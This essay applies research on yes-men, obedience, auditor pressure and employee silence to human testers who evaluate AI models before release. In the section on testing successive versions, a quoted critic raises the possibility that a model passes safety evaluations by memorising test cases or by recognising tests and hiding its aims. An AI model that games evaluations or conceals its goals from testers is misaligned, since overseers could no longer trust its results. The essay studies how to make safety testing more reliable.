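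In the model, the boss therefore does best to promise to let some projects run even though she expects them to lose money. If she can't make that promise credible, warnings may become so expensive that she stops asking for them. This conclusion doesn't apply to dangerous AI models. The boss bears the whole loss from a bad project, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm people outside the company, who gain nothing from its more diligent staff.

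Whether the rest of the argument applies depends on the tester's job. Someone who tests a safeguard she built is much like the employee in the model. A tester who had no part in building the AI system is closer to an independent auditor. Levitt and Snyder point out that such an auditor has no reason to hide problems he didn't cause, until he overlooks something and has his own mistake to hide. An AI tester who approved last month's version is in that position if she finds the same flaw in this month's.

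The theoretical model also shows why superiors' response to a warning matters. If they cancel the release, they may never find out whether the tester was right, so they can't tell a careful warning from a careless one. Having another team run a more thorough test teaches them something about both the AI model and the tester.

People also withhold bad news in much simpler settings. In the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected the other player to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. A superior who treats a report without caveats as good news may therefore get fewer caveats.

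### When pay depends on the superior's opinion

Testers can be given a bonus for being right only if someone finds out who was right. If nobody does, a superior can only compare the tester's report with the superior's own impression. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this comparison gives employees a reason to agree with their bosses, even though the boss introduced it to make them work harder.

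Suppose a superior's rough impression of a model's risk has an average squared error of 4, and a tester's estimate has an average squared error of 1 if she works carefully and 2 if she doesn't. If their errors are independent, the average squared gap between the two opinions is 5 if she is careful and 6 if she isn't. Rewarding the tester for a small gap therefore rewards care, even though the superior knows less than she does.

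Now suppose the tester hears the superior's opinion before she reports. She can reduce the gap to zero by repeating it, so effort spent learning what the superior thinks benefits her more than effort spent on the model. The superior's error stays at 4, whereas combining two honest estimates would have cut it to 0.8. The superior may also mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must trade effort against honesty. They show that a well-designed contract can secure both, so the problem may lie in how firms write contracts. In Nyman and Cummins's *Yes Men in Tournaments*, competition between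 employees can make them agree too much with preconceived notions even when no boss pays for agreement.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* objects that Prendergast's theory doesn't fit how bosses behave. A boss who followed its logic would hide her opinion until the employee had reported, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that this is because their own superiors judge them in the same way, and would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with her. One reader doubted that yes-men were common. He said contradicting management was more fashionable where he had worked, and guessed that this was typical of engineering. That could be true of AI companies too, but a tester who enjoys contradicting her superior in a meeting may still hesitate to do it in a report that affects her appraisal.

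### When blocking is the safe choice

Private incentives can also make a tester too cautious. Suppose she has the power to block a model, her superiors blame her for missed hazards as before, and she loses nothing from delay. Her expected loss is then 20p if she approves, perhaps 1 in time and trouble if she escalates, and zero if she blocks. She will therefore practise defensive rejection, blocking every model about which she has the slightest doubt. When p is 3 per cent, the company's expected loss is 97 if she blocks and 5 if she escalates.

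Her choice changes if she bears a small part of the loss from delay. If she loses 5 for each needless block, she does best to approve when p is below 5 per cent, escalate between 5 and 80 per cent, and block above that. This is still far from the company's own range of 0.5 to 95 per cent, but she now has a reason to escalate. It is hard to know which blocks were needless, because no one can observe whether a model that never shipped would have done harm.

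In a version of Levitt and Snyder's model, the employee decides whether to cancel a project, and his decision depends heavily on how he is paid. If he is paid 12 for success and 6 for cancelling, he cancels projects with less than a 50 per cent chance of success, as his boss would want. If cancelling paid 10, he would cancel every project with less than an 83 per cent chance, including many good ones.

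Few testers at AI companies can block a model alone, so defensive rejection is more likely among senior people who can. Testers who can't are more likely to practice a weaker form of it, recommending against every release. Superiors who have watched someone block several models that looked harmless may take away her power to block, and then discount her concerns when she escalates.

### Testing until a version passes

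During development, a company tests many versions of the same model. When one fails, developers change it and test again, which is how testing is supposed to improve a product. But a failure creates more work for everyone and a pass ends that work, so testing tends to stop at the first pass, whether or not that pass is genuine.

Suppose an unsafe version has a 20 per cent chance of passing by mistake. If the company tests five such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, even if no tester does anything wrong.

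A superior who hears only that the final version passed will be too confident in it. Suppose she initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that safe versions pass 90 per cent of the time. If only one version was tested, a pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to 18 per cent. If five versions were tested and are either all safe or all unsafe, learning that at least one passed lowers that probability only to 40 per cent. The tester therefore needs to report how many versions failed as well as the score of the one that passed.

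In practice, the risk could be lower or higher than the 67 per cent in this example. Changes between tests may make the model safer. Versions of one model also resemble each other, so a test that catches one unsafe version is likely to catch the next, which lowers the chance of a false pass somewhere in the series. But if developers use the results to guide training, the model may learn to behave well only on the test cases, and each later version becomes more likely to pass by mistake.

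A critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes the company's tests of the model, argued that passing those tests was weak evidence of safety. He understood Anthropic to have run the same evaluations on many snapshots during training, used the results to steer the training, and stopped once enough of them passed. The final model would then pass because it had been selected for passing. A model that had in effect memorised the test cases would also pass, as would one that recognised the tests and hid its aims.

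Two of the card's co-authors replied. One said the description was wrong for this release, because Anthropic had not worked hard to make the model pass its alignment assessment and had kept adapting its tests instead of relying on a fixed set. He conceded that adapting the tests doesn't remove the problem, since a company can also keep changing a model until its best testers no longer find anything. He added that Anthropic's case for releasing the model rested on its limited abilities, and that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove it safe.

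The other co-author said that the team kept testing until it was reasonably confident of having "no remaining issues severe enough to be worth delaying the launch over". Where one evaluation had influenced training, the team gave more weight to others, though it had not held any back until the end. His stopping rule is stricter than waiting for a pass, but it takes delay into account, so the people applying it have to weigh a doubtful finding against a launch their colleagues are waiting for.

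The critic suggested keeping some evaluations back and using them only once, after all other work on the model was finished. He admitted this is harder than it sounds. If the model fails the final test, the company will presumably try to fix it and test it again, and it will then be using that test to guide development too.

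## How far do subordinates adopt a superior's view?

A superior sometimes tells a tester what she would like the report to conclude. In the invented hacking test, she might say that the three doubtful failures should count as failures. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where the tester goes along to keep the superior's approval, from informational influence, where the tester goes along because she takes the superior's view as evidence. The tester may be right to treat it as evidence if the superior has read hundreds of such logs.

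### Orders from a stranger

Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reports the best-known experiment on obedience. Forty men came to a Yale University laboratory for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the other man was Milgram's accomplice. Twenty-six of the 40 (65 per cent) went on to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

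Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes variations of an experiment in which participants were told to give another person electric shocks. When two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, only four of 40 went to the end. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, none of 20 did. But when someone else pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed until the end. Most AI testers are closer to this last position, since they supply a score and somebody else launches the model. Obedience fell to 40 per cent when the victim sat in the same room, but AI testers never see the people a dangerous model might harm.

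Critics dispute what Milgram's 65 per cent obedience rate measures. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many participants must have guessed that no university would let a man be seriously hurt. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only a little over half said they had fully believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his data in 2020 and found that those who believed this were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants cooperated because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose, rather than because they were obeying orders. The experimenter's most order-like prompt, that the participant had no other choice, was the least effective, which supports their view. If they are right, a tester is more likely to yield to a superior who appeals to the company's mission than to one who gives her an order.

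The effect of peers who refuse is also less certain than Milgram's variation suggests. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009 but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy per cent of participants in the basic version were ready to go further, compared with 63 per cent of those who had watched one other person refuse.

A 1966 hospital study comes closer to a tester's work, because the subordinates were professionals with rules to follow. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and tell each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. Yet when the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have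 refused, so people's predictions of their own resistance are a poor guide to what they will do.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues as they normally would. Only two of 18 were ready to give the excessive dose as ordered. The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish whether knowing the drug or consulting colleagues made the difference. A tester who runs a familiar test in a team is in a similar position to Rank and Jacobson's nurses. One who works alone on a new kind of hazard, with a threshold nobody has applied before, is more like Hofling's nurses, who had never heard of the drug, and has less basis for questioning a confident superior.

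### Auditors who are told to sign

F. Todd DeZoort and Alan Lord tested Milgram's question in accounting, in an experiment with 146 auditors from one international firm (Behavioral Research in Accounting, 1994). Each auditor read three short cases and stated how likely they were to take certain actions. The researchers randomly assigned the auditors to receive no instruction, an improper instruction from a manager, or the same kind of instruction from a partner, who ranks higher. Auditors who received an improper instruction from either were significantly more likely to say they would break professional norms or standards. Partners had more effect than managers in two of the three cases. The auditors' general attitudes to authority, as reported on a questionnaire, made no significant difference, so hiring people who say they distrust authority may not solve the problem.

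Stating an intention is easier than signing a document. In *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses* (2001), the same researchers, Lord and DeZoort, asked for a definite decision. *Tekanan Pengaruh Sosial dalam Menjelaskan Hubungan Moral Reasoning terhadap Keputusan Auditor* (Faisal, 2007), an Indonesian study of the same kind of pressure, reuses their case and describes it in detail.

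An auditor has just taken over a client from a colleague. She can't verify the existence or value of assets recorded at $2.5 million, so she proposes writing them off. The client's finance chief objects and threatens to replace her. He wants to keep the assets on the books and depreciate them equally over five years, starting this year, which would leave $2 million at the year's end. The auditor must decide what balance to approve.

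One group of participants heard nothing more. A second group learned that the previous auditor had advised against any adjustment, explaining only that there had never been one before. The third group learned that the partner agreed with them that nothing supported the assets but, to keep the client, was telling them to do as the finance chief asked.

In Lord and DeZoort's experiment, a partner's instruction made auditors more willing to approve a misstated balance, but a colleague's advice had no significant effect. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) and *Contextual factors, obedience pressure and accounting decision-making* (Daneshfar and Hashemiyeh Fahadani) both summarise the result this way, although Faisal reads the original as showing that colleagues had an effect too.

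The usual explanation is that colleagues of equal rank can't reward or punish each other. The colleague in this case had also moved to other work, so the new auditor had little reason to fear his disapproval.

Faisal's figures show how strong the partner's influence can be. His participants were 92 students in a professional accounting programme, most of whom he assumed were already working as junior auditors. Without further instruction, 20 of 30 approved a balance of zero and one approved exactly $2 million, the finance chief's figure. After the partner's instruction, two of 32 approved zero and 23 approved exactly $2 million. The average balance rose from about $270,000 to $1.69 million. The colleague's advice raised it almost as much, to $1.4 million, in contrast to most accounts of the original study. Faisal suspects that some students didn't fully understand the case, and students may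 yield more readily than experienced auditors.

Even among the students given no instruction, a third approved some balance for assets they couldn't verify. They had still read about the finance chief's threat, so they were under some pressure. A tester at an AI company may feel similar pressure from a product team that needs her to pass the model, although that team is part of her own company.

The partner in this case concedes the auditor's point, gives her no reason to think the assets exist, and asks her to sign anyway, so her compliance is a fairly pure case of normative influence. A superior in an AI company would seldom tell a tester to approve a model he admits is dangerous. He is more likely to say that the doubtful failures don't mean much. The experiment shows that professionals can yield without any reason to change their minds, but not how many would change their minds if a superior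 offered a plausible interpretation of the results.

### Requests, colleagues and responsibility

Subordinates may move towards a superior's view without being ordered to. *The effect of CEO social influence pressure on CFO financial reporting decisions* (Bishop, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2014) describes a study in which 69 finance chiefs of public companies first decided on an adjustment to the value of a company's inventory. Their chief executive then asked some of them to revise it so that the company would meet its earnings target, and ordered others to do so. Both groups moved their figures towards what the chief executive wanted, with no significant difference between them. With only about 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

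The finance chiefs who received a request reported no more pressure than those who received neither a request nor an order, yet they revised their figures. An AI company that surveyed its testers about pressure could therefore get reassuring answers while superiors were influencing the results. Finance chiefs with more accounting experience revised less, which gives some reason to assign experienced testers to the most uncertain results.

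Similarly, in *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making*, experienced auditors generally resisted explicit pressure from clients to accept aggressive accounting, but were more likely to agree when the pressure was subtle. Clients are not superiors, and auditors learn to be wary of them. Still, people may find a blunt demand easier to recognise and refuse than a subtle one.

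The evidence on colleagues is mixed. *The impact of social influence pressures, commitment, and personality on judgments* (Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand) found that pressure from partners impaired the judgments of auditors in Japan, while pressure from colleagues had no significant effect, the same pattern Lord and DeZoort found. *Essays on Auditor Independence* (Nasution, 2013) reports that both impaired judgments among auditors in Indonesia, and points to a culture that accepts large differences in power and puts less weight on the individual. Pressure from colleagues can also encourage caution. Wang cites a recent experiment in which a situation designed to increase pressure to conform made senior audit reviewers more careful.

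In the audit case, the colleague had no authority and supplied no evidence. But an AI tester who takes over an evaluation may find that her predecessor wrote that a certain kind of failure is always harmless. She could reasonably treat that note as evidence, so colleagues may influence AI testers more than Lord and DeZoort's result suggests. The audit case also includes no colleague who refuses to sign, so it can't show whether such an ally would help.

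People yield more easily if they feel that the decision belongs to someone else. In *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility*, Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006) studied 77 management accountants whose superior wanted them to pad a budget, against an explicit company policy. Most saw an ethical conflict, but almost half padded the budget under pressure. According to Daneshfar and Hashemiyeh Fahadani, those who were willing to do it tended to feel less responsible for the budget. A tester at a company where a committee advises and the chief executive decides can easily feel less responsible for a launch in the same way, but she is still responsible for whether doubtful failures are reported to them.

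Johnson, Lowe and Reckers (2015), in *The Influence of Mood on Subordinates' Ability to Resist Coercive Pressure*, used work-related events to put 170 audit seniors from two large firms into different moods, then asked how they would respond to improper instructions in six cases. Low energy, fear and a feeling of insignificance all affected how willing they were to comply. Their willingness was high overall, so better morale alone is unlikely to prevent compliance. Like the 1994 experiment, the study is limited because participants reported only what they would do.

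Studies conflict on whether professional commitment protects against pressure. Lord and DeZoort found that auditors' commitment to their firm affected how they responded to pressure, but their commitment to the profession and their level of moral reasoning did not. Clayton and Staden's (2015) survey of accountants in Australia and New Zealand, *The Impact of Social Influence Pressure on the Ethical Decision Making*, found that high commitment did reduce the effect of pressure, according to Daneshfar and Hashemiyeh Fahadani's review. AI testers have no long-established profession with its own licences and disciplinary bodies, so even if professional commitment protects auditors, testers may have less of it.

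### When the superior's view changes the evidence

A tester can also adopt her superior's view without feeling that she has given way. In *Predecisional Distortion of Evidence as a Consequence of Real-Time Audit Review* (T. Jeffrey Wilks, 2002), auditors judged whether a client was likely to stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before they weighed the evidence, and others only afterwards. The first group read each piece of evidence as more favourable to the partner's view, and their final judgments were closer to it. If they had only wanted to please the partner, they could have changed their conclusions without changing how they read the evidence.

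A superior may influence a subordinate's view without giving an opinion, just by choosing what to talk about. Wang describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which auditors rated an accounting estimate as more or less risky depending on which evidence their supervisor emphasized. A supervisor who tells an AI tester to "look at how many runs failed because of formatting" could influence the tester's judgment in the same way as one who says "I think the model is safe".

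Small distortions add up when there are several pieces of evidence. Suppose the tester initially puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 3 per cent, and that each of the three doubtful failures, read without bias, doubles the odds. She should then end at about 20 per cent. If her superior's view leads her to treat each failure as raising the odds by only a fifth, she ends at about 5 per cent. Given her private stakes in the earlier example, a warning is worthwhile for her only above 11 per cent, so she approves a model she would otherwise have warned about, while believing that she has weighed every log fairly.

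This finding probably applies to AI testing better than the findings on improper orders do. Whether a business will survive and what a doubtful score means are both uncertain, and honest experts can disagree about them. A tester has a vaguer standard to apply, so she may have even more room to interpret the evidence as her superior does.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. People who know their audience's view and haven't yet formed their own tend to adopt a position the audience will accept. If they don't know the audience's view, they think more self-critically and look for objections in advance. Those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it. Accountability works best if people learn of it before they form an opinion,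 and if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how they reached the judgment rather than how it turned out.

Telling a tester that she will have to answer to her superior can therefore help or harm. An early experiment by Lord, summarised by Daneshfar and Hashemiyeh Fahadani, found that auditors who were accountable for their decisions were less likely to approve the accounts without reservations than auditors guaranteed anonymity. But Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that accountability could make a tester more agreeable if she answers only to a superior who clearly wants a launch. A superior in an AI company can't easily keep her view secret, because the tester can usually infer it from the launch date. The tester would find it harder to guess the views of a reviewer with no stake in that date.

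Wilks's result supports having the tester record her reading of a test result before she hears her superior's. But Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that once she has committed herself, she may defend a mistaken reading against good reasons to change it. She could reduce this risk by recording a probability and what would change it, instead of a verdict.

Most of the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed took place in laboratories, where participants justified themselves to strangers they would never meet again. A tester reports to the same superior for years, so she learns in detail what the superior prefers and has more to lose if the superior is disappointed.

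### When deferring is reasonable

A superior often knows more than the tester. She may have results from other tests, experience of earlier models, or confidential information about how the company will limit access. A tester who never changed her estimate in response to a superior's view would be ignoring evidence.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe, and her superior says it looks safe. If the superior would say this about 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the tester should lower her estimate to 2.4 per cent. If eagerness to launch would lead the superior to say it about 95 per cent of safe models and 70 per cent of unsafe ones, the tester should lower her estimate only to 7.6 per cent. If the superior calls every model safe, the tester has no reason to change her estimate. She also has no reason to change it if the superior's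 opinion rests entirely on her own summary, because she has already taken that evidence into account.

The tester should still escalate at 2.4 per cent. With the losses from the earlier example, it is worth passing a result to a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of unsafe models when p is above about 1.9 per cent. She can reasonably accept most of what her immediate superior says and still want somebody else to see the result. If the superior's view has already made the three failures look harmless to her, she also shouldn't count it twice by lowering p again out of deference.

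Auditing standards offer a practical way to separate the two kinds of influence. Wang explains that a partner directs and reviews the work, so his comment on an estimate is a legitimate input but not evidence about the account. Wang derives the rule that a judgment should change only when someone gives a new reason, and that the record should show what changed. In the hacking test, "we repaired this format error on the last two models and their scores didn't move" is a reason to lower the estimate if the superior can produce those results. "I'm not worried about those three" is a reason only if she can say why.

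The rule is a little too strict for tacit expertise. A superior who has seen many models may correctly sense that a log is harmless before she can explain why. The tester could give that judgment some weight if the superior has a record of being right, but such records are rare in AI testing. Since the tester can't check the superior's instinct, it is safer to report their two estimates separately.

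Wang draws on the organisational theorist Herbert Simon, who argued that subordinates follow a superior's instructions within a "zone of acceptance" without considering the merits, and judge for themselves only outside it. Organisations couldn't function otherwise. A tester shouldn't need a justification for being told which model to test first. But when a result is ambiguous, the superior relies on her for information. If she accepts an instruction about what the result means as she would one about scheduling, the superior learns nothing new from her report.

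### Does ambiguity make yielding easier?

In most of these experiments, yielding was clearly wrong. The nurses had a maximum dose on the label, the management accountants had an explicit policy, and Lord and DeZoort's auditors had a partner who agreed that nothing supported the assets. An AI tester with a doubtful score may break no rule by yielding. Daneshfar and Hashemiyeh Fahadani suggest that an explicit conflict with laws or professional standards could affect how accountants respond to pressure, but found no studies that tested this.

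An experiment on eyewitnesses by Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman (1996) suggests that ambiguity affects conformity most when the stakes are high. Participants briefly saw a picture of a suspect and then had to pick him out of a line-up, after accomplices had given a wrong answer. When the task was easy, making it important cut conformity from 33 to 16 per cent. When it was hard, making it important raised conformity from 35 to 51 per cent. People who cared about being right relied on others mainly when they couldn't see well themselves. The accomplices were peers, so the study doesn't measure the influence of a superior, who may also seem more knowledgeable. But it suggests that telling testers how important their work is could make them defer more on the results that are hardest to interpret.

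There is little direct evidence from auditing. In *Do Obedience Pressure and Task Complexity Affect Audit Decision?*, Cahyaningrum and Utami (2015) gave 80 accounting students tasks with high or low complexity and high or low pressure from above. They treat unclear information as part of complexity. Pressure and complexity each made the students' decisions less accurate, and the group with low pressure and low complexity did best. However, complexity isn't the same as ambiguity, and a confusing task can make a student less accurate even if the student doesn't yield to anyone.

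Ambiguity also makes it easier to yield to a superior. Lord and DeZoort's auditors had to sign a figure that they and the partner both knew was unsupported, and an investigator could later have proved it. A tester who accepts that three failures were genuine is adopting a defensible interpretation, and nobody may ever be able to show that she believed otherwise. She may not know herself whether her superior persuaded her or just pressured her into agreeing.

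Ambiguity also gives a tester a milder way to resist. Lord and DeZoort's participants had to choose a balance, so they could hardly avoid either siding with the partner or opposing him. A tester can report her superior's reading next to her own and ask someone else to look at the logs, without accusing anybody of misconduct. The audit experiments didn't measure how many people would do this. Their compliance rates may therefore overstate how often testers would give in where escalation is easy, and understate it where the superior can treat the meaning of a doubtful score as already settled.

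## Why do people hold back doubts when nobody has told them to?

A tester may leave the three doubtful failures out of her report even though no superior has mentioned them. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries about what they kept from their bosses. Thirty-four (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up.

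Of the 40 people asked why they kept quiet, 30 per cent feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, 22.5 per cent feared punishment, such as losing a promotion, and a fifth didn't want to embarrass or harm somebody else. Many gave several reasons, and each reason was given by only one more person than the next, so the order means little.

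Milliken and colleagues suggest that people fear being labelled a "troublemaker" because coworkers would then trust them less and leave them out of discussions. Without their coworkers' help, they would do their jobs worse, which would seem to confirm the label. An AI tester could be especially exposed because she often depends on the model's developers for access to new versions and help with the test set-up.

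The 85 per cent figure overstates how often people hide technical findings. It includes silence about pay, careers and incompetent colleagues, while 35 per cent of the interviewees mentioned keeping quiet about problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. The interviewees were also fairly young part-time business students describing past events from memory. Those who could speak up about only some issues usually felt free to discuss a particular task or project, but not the organisation in general. A tester might therefore find it easier to question one score than to tell her superior that the company's hacking tests are too weak to rule anything out.

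Even people with little to lose dislike delivering bad news. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described an experiment in which a caller left good or bad news for another participant. People passed on the good news more readily and more fully, a pattern Rosen and Tesser named the "mum effect". Later research reviewed by Milliken and colleagues suggests that the effect is stronger when the news goes to a superior. Some studies found that subordinates filtered information more if they wanted promotion or distrusted their boss, but the evidence is inconsistent.

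Jeff Smith and Mark Keil (2003) applied this research to software projects, where senior managers may not learn that a project is in trouble until it is too late to save money by cancelling it. Software projects resemble AI development in their tight schedules and in how hard it is for outsiders to see progress. In Smith and Keil's theoretical model, a person has to judge that a problem ought to be reported, accept that reporting it is her responsibility, and then decide to do it. A tester who sees a clear failure has no trouble making the first judgment, but one who sees nine successes and three doubtful failures may never conclude that she has a problem to report.

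### The rule about solid data

Many employees follow unspoken rules about when it is proper to speak. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) identified such rules through interviews at a large corporation, then used surveys to find out whether people elsewhere shared them. It found that the rules discouraged even suggestions meant to help the company.

According to *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's summary of the research, five beliefs help to explain employees' silence where other factors don't. The first three are that employees should have solid data or a solution before they speak, should not go over their boss's head, and should not embarrass the boss in front of others. The other two are that the boss identifies with the way things are done, and so will take a suggestion as criticism, and that speaking up will harm their careers.

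People who follow such rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Glassenberg's *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012) attributes the rules partly to people's dealings with authority over time. If so, a tester may bring the rules from an earlier job, and a new superior who welcomes doubts could still hear few.

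When testers feel they need solid data before speaking up, they are most likely to hold back ambiguous results. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve more than 50 per cent of a pool of exercises, and the tester speaks up only if the 95 per cent confidence interval around its score lies entirely above that threshold. In a test of 20 exercises, the model would have to solve at least 15. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the pool needs the safeguards, but it would solve 15 or more only about 13 times in 100, and the tester would say nothing the other 87 times.

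With 200 exercises, she would have solid data on the same model more than 80 times in 100. But running ten times as many exercises takes time and computing power, and she probably has to ask her superior for both, which the rule stops her from doing until she has solid data.

Waiting for strong evidence before speaking up is sensible for some claims, such as that a model is dangerous, because superiors would soon tire of hunches. But a tester who escalates an uncertain result is claiming only that it is uncertain, and her logs already support that. She shouldn't withhold it just because she can't yet prove a stronger claim.

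The other rules also make it harder for her to speak up. If her superior designed the test, a question about the answer format may sound like criticism of his work. If he dismisses the question, she can't ask someone who could settle it without breaking the rule against going over his head.

### How auditors handle an unclear finding

In *It Goes Without Saying*, Kadous, Proell and colleagues (2018) tested whether ambiguity keeps people quiet by studying junior auditors, who gather most of the evidence in an audit. American auditing standards require junior auditors to raise potentially important issues with their superiors, and require the superiors to encourage them to do so.

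In the main experiment, 117 staff auditors with about a year's experience read about a team auditing a medical device manufacturer, behind schedule and under pressure to keep costs down. A low-level employee of the client tells a staff auditor something that, if true, means the team should test more of the inventory. The researchers made this information more ambiguous in some versions by describing its source as unreliable rather than reliable. They also varied whether the senior in charge emphasised learning and self-improvement or promotion and rewards. Each participant read all four versions and rated, from 0 to 100, how comfortable a typical staff auditor would be suggesting more work.

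| | Senior emphasises learning | Senior emphasises career success |
|---|---|---|
| More ambiguous issue | 59.6 | 39.5 |
| Less ambiguous issue | 68.9 | 50.7 |

Ambiguity lowered the average comfort rating by about 10 points, and a career-minded senior lowered it by about 19. Kadous and colleagues had expected the senior's goals to matter most when the issue was unclear, but they mattered about equally for clear and unclear issues. Participants thought an auditor would be more comfortable raising an unclear issue with a senior who cared about learning than a clear one with a senior who cared about careers. Even in the most favourable version, the rating was well short of 100, although auditing standards required the auditor to speak.

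The researchers argue that ambiguity makes silence easier to justify. An auditor who would rather not cause extra work can persuade herself that an unclear issue isn't worth her superior's time. This is harder when the issue is clear, because keeping quiet would plainly violate the standards.

Another experiment with 60 accounting students, all former audit interns, gave similar results. This time the possible mistake was the senior's own, and the case described the information simply as "highly ambiguous" or "not at all ambiguous". Ratings of willingness to speak averaged 52.8 for the ambiguous issue and 68.9 for the clear one. It made no difference whether the emphasis on learning or careers came from the senior or from the firm's culture.

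Another 120 students rated how willing they would be to speak up themselves. Under a senior who stressed careers, willingness averaged 61.8 when the priority was low cost and 72.5 when it was high quality. Under a senior who stressed learning, willingness averaged about 75 with either priority. So if an AI company's leaders talk mainly about promotions, its testers may pay closer attention to whether those leaders currently favour caution.

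These experiments measured opinions about imaginary situations, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When 45 staff auditors rated their own willingness to speak to a career-minded senior, the averages were 72.0 for an ambiguous issue and 84.3 for a clear one, far above the 39.5 and 50.7 for a typical colleague's comfort. Part of that difference may come from asking about willingness rather than comfort, but Kadous and colleagues think people also exaggerate their own readiness to speak. Participants who read several versions could have guessed what the researchers were looking for, but that can't explain the effect of ambiguity in a smaller follow-up, where 51 accounting graduates each read only one version and the gap between clear and ambiguous issues was 15 points.

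Leaders also affect which issues they hear about. *Team-Oriented Leadership and Auditors' Willingness to Raise Audit Issues* (Nelson, Proell and Randel, 2016) reports a survey of working audit teams and four experiments. In the survey, people were more willing to speak up if they thought their leader cared about the team's success rather than personal advancement. The experiments with audit seniors supported this, and the seniors were also more willing to raise issues that matched the leader's concerns. An AI team lead who talks mostly about the schedule may quickly hear about a broken script that is slowing the tests, but not about a doubtful result that needs another week.

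Employees also learn from one another what to keep quiet about. Of the 34 people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had held something back, 26 said that co-workers knew of the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Some had watched a boss humiliate a colleague for speaking up. If five testers have seen the doubtful failures and none mentions them, their superior may conclude that all five found nothing wrong.

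*Friends in Low Places* (2020), by Emily Griffith, Kathryn Kadous and Chad Proell, examines how a peer's advice and the feedback staff auditors expect from leaders affect their willingness to speak up. In the earlier experiments, a colleague advised an auditor to approve an unsupported figure. Here the auditor is still deciding whether an issue is worth mentioning, and a peer can seem well placed to judge that. But a peer who knows what the superior will tolerate may never have read the test logs, and so may give poor advice about what the result means.

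Co-workers also influence whether people report misconduct. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes a survey at a multinational company in which employees were less likely to report wrongdoing if they thought poorly of either their boss's ethics or their co-workers'. Better leadership alone may not be enough to get people to speak up. This finding may only partly apply to ambiguous test results, which usually involve no wrongdoing.

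### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a common name for conditions in which people speak up. In a 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that may sound ignorant. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors.

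Edmondson's study found only a correlation. Feeling safe may lead people to discuss errors, but discussing errors without bad consequences may also make a team feel safe, and a good leader may bring about both. In her earlier hospital research, units with better leadership recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Similarly, when a testing team reports few doubts, the model may be harmless or the testers may be afraid to speak up.

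Experiments can separate cause from effect better. *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors* (2021) describes an experiment that compares environments of high and low perceived safety, but its participants are graduate students. Kadous and colleagues cite Anna Gold and others (2014), who found that auditors were unwilling to report a colleague's known error when their firm had a culture of blame. That finding concerns a definite mistake, whereas a tester with an ambiguous result may trust her team completely and still think she has nothing worth reporting.

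Psychological safety also affects only what people say, not how their concerns are handled. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, considers recording, investigating and resolving concerns part of a good speak-up culture. A superior could thank a tester warmly for mentioning the three failures and then launch the model without looking at them, and her team might still score high for psychological safety in a survey.

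### Fear, futility or a weak finding?

A tester may also be right to stay silent. She may think the finding is weak, or know from experience that her superior won't act on it. Someone who knows only that she said nothing will find it hard to tell these reasons from fear.

Let p again be the probability that the model is unsafe, and let q be the chance that her superior acts on a warning. Let V be the value she places on preventing the harm, and C what speaking up costs her personally. If preventing harm is her only reason to speak, she does so when

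pqV > C.

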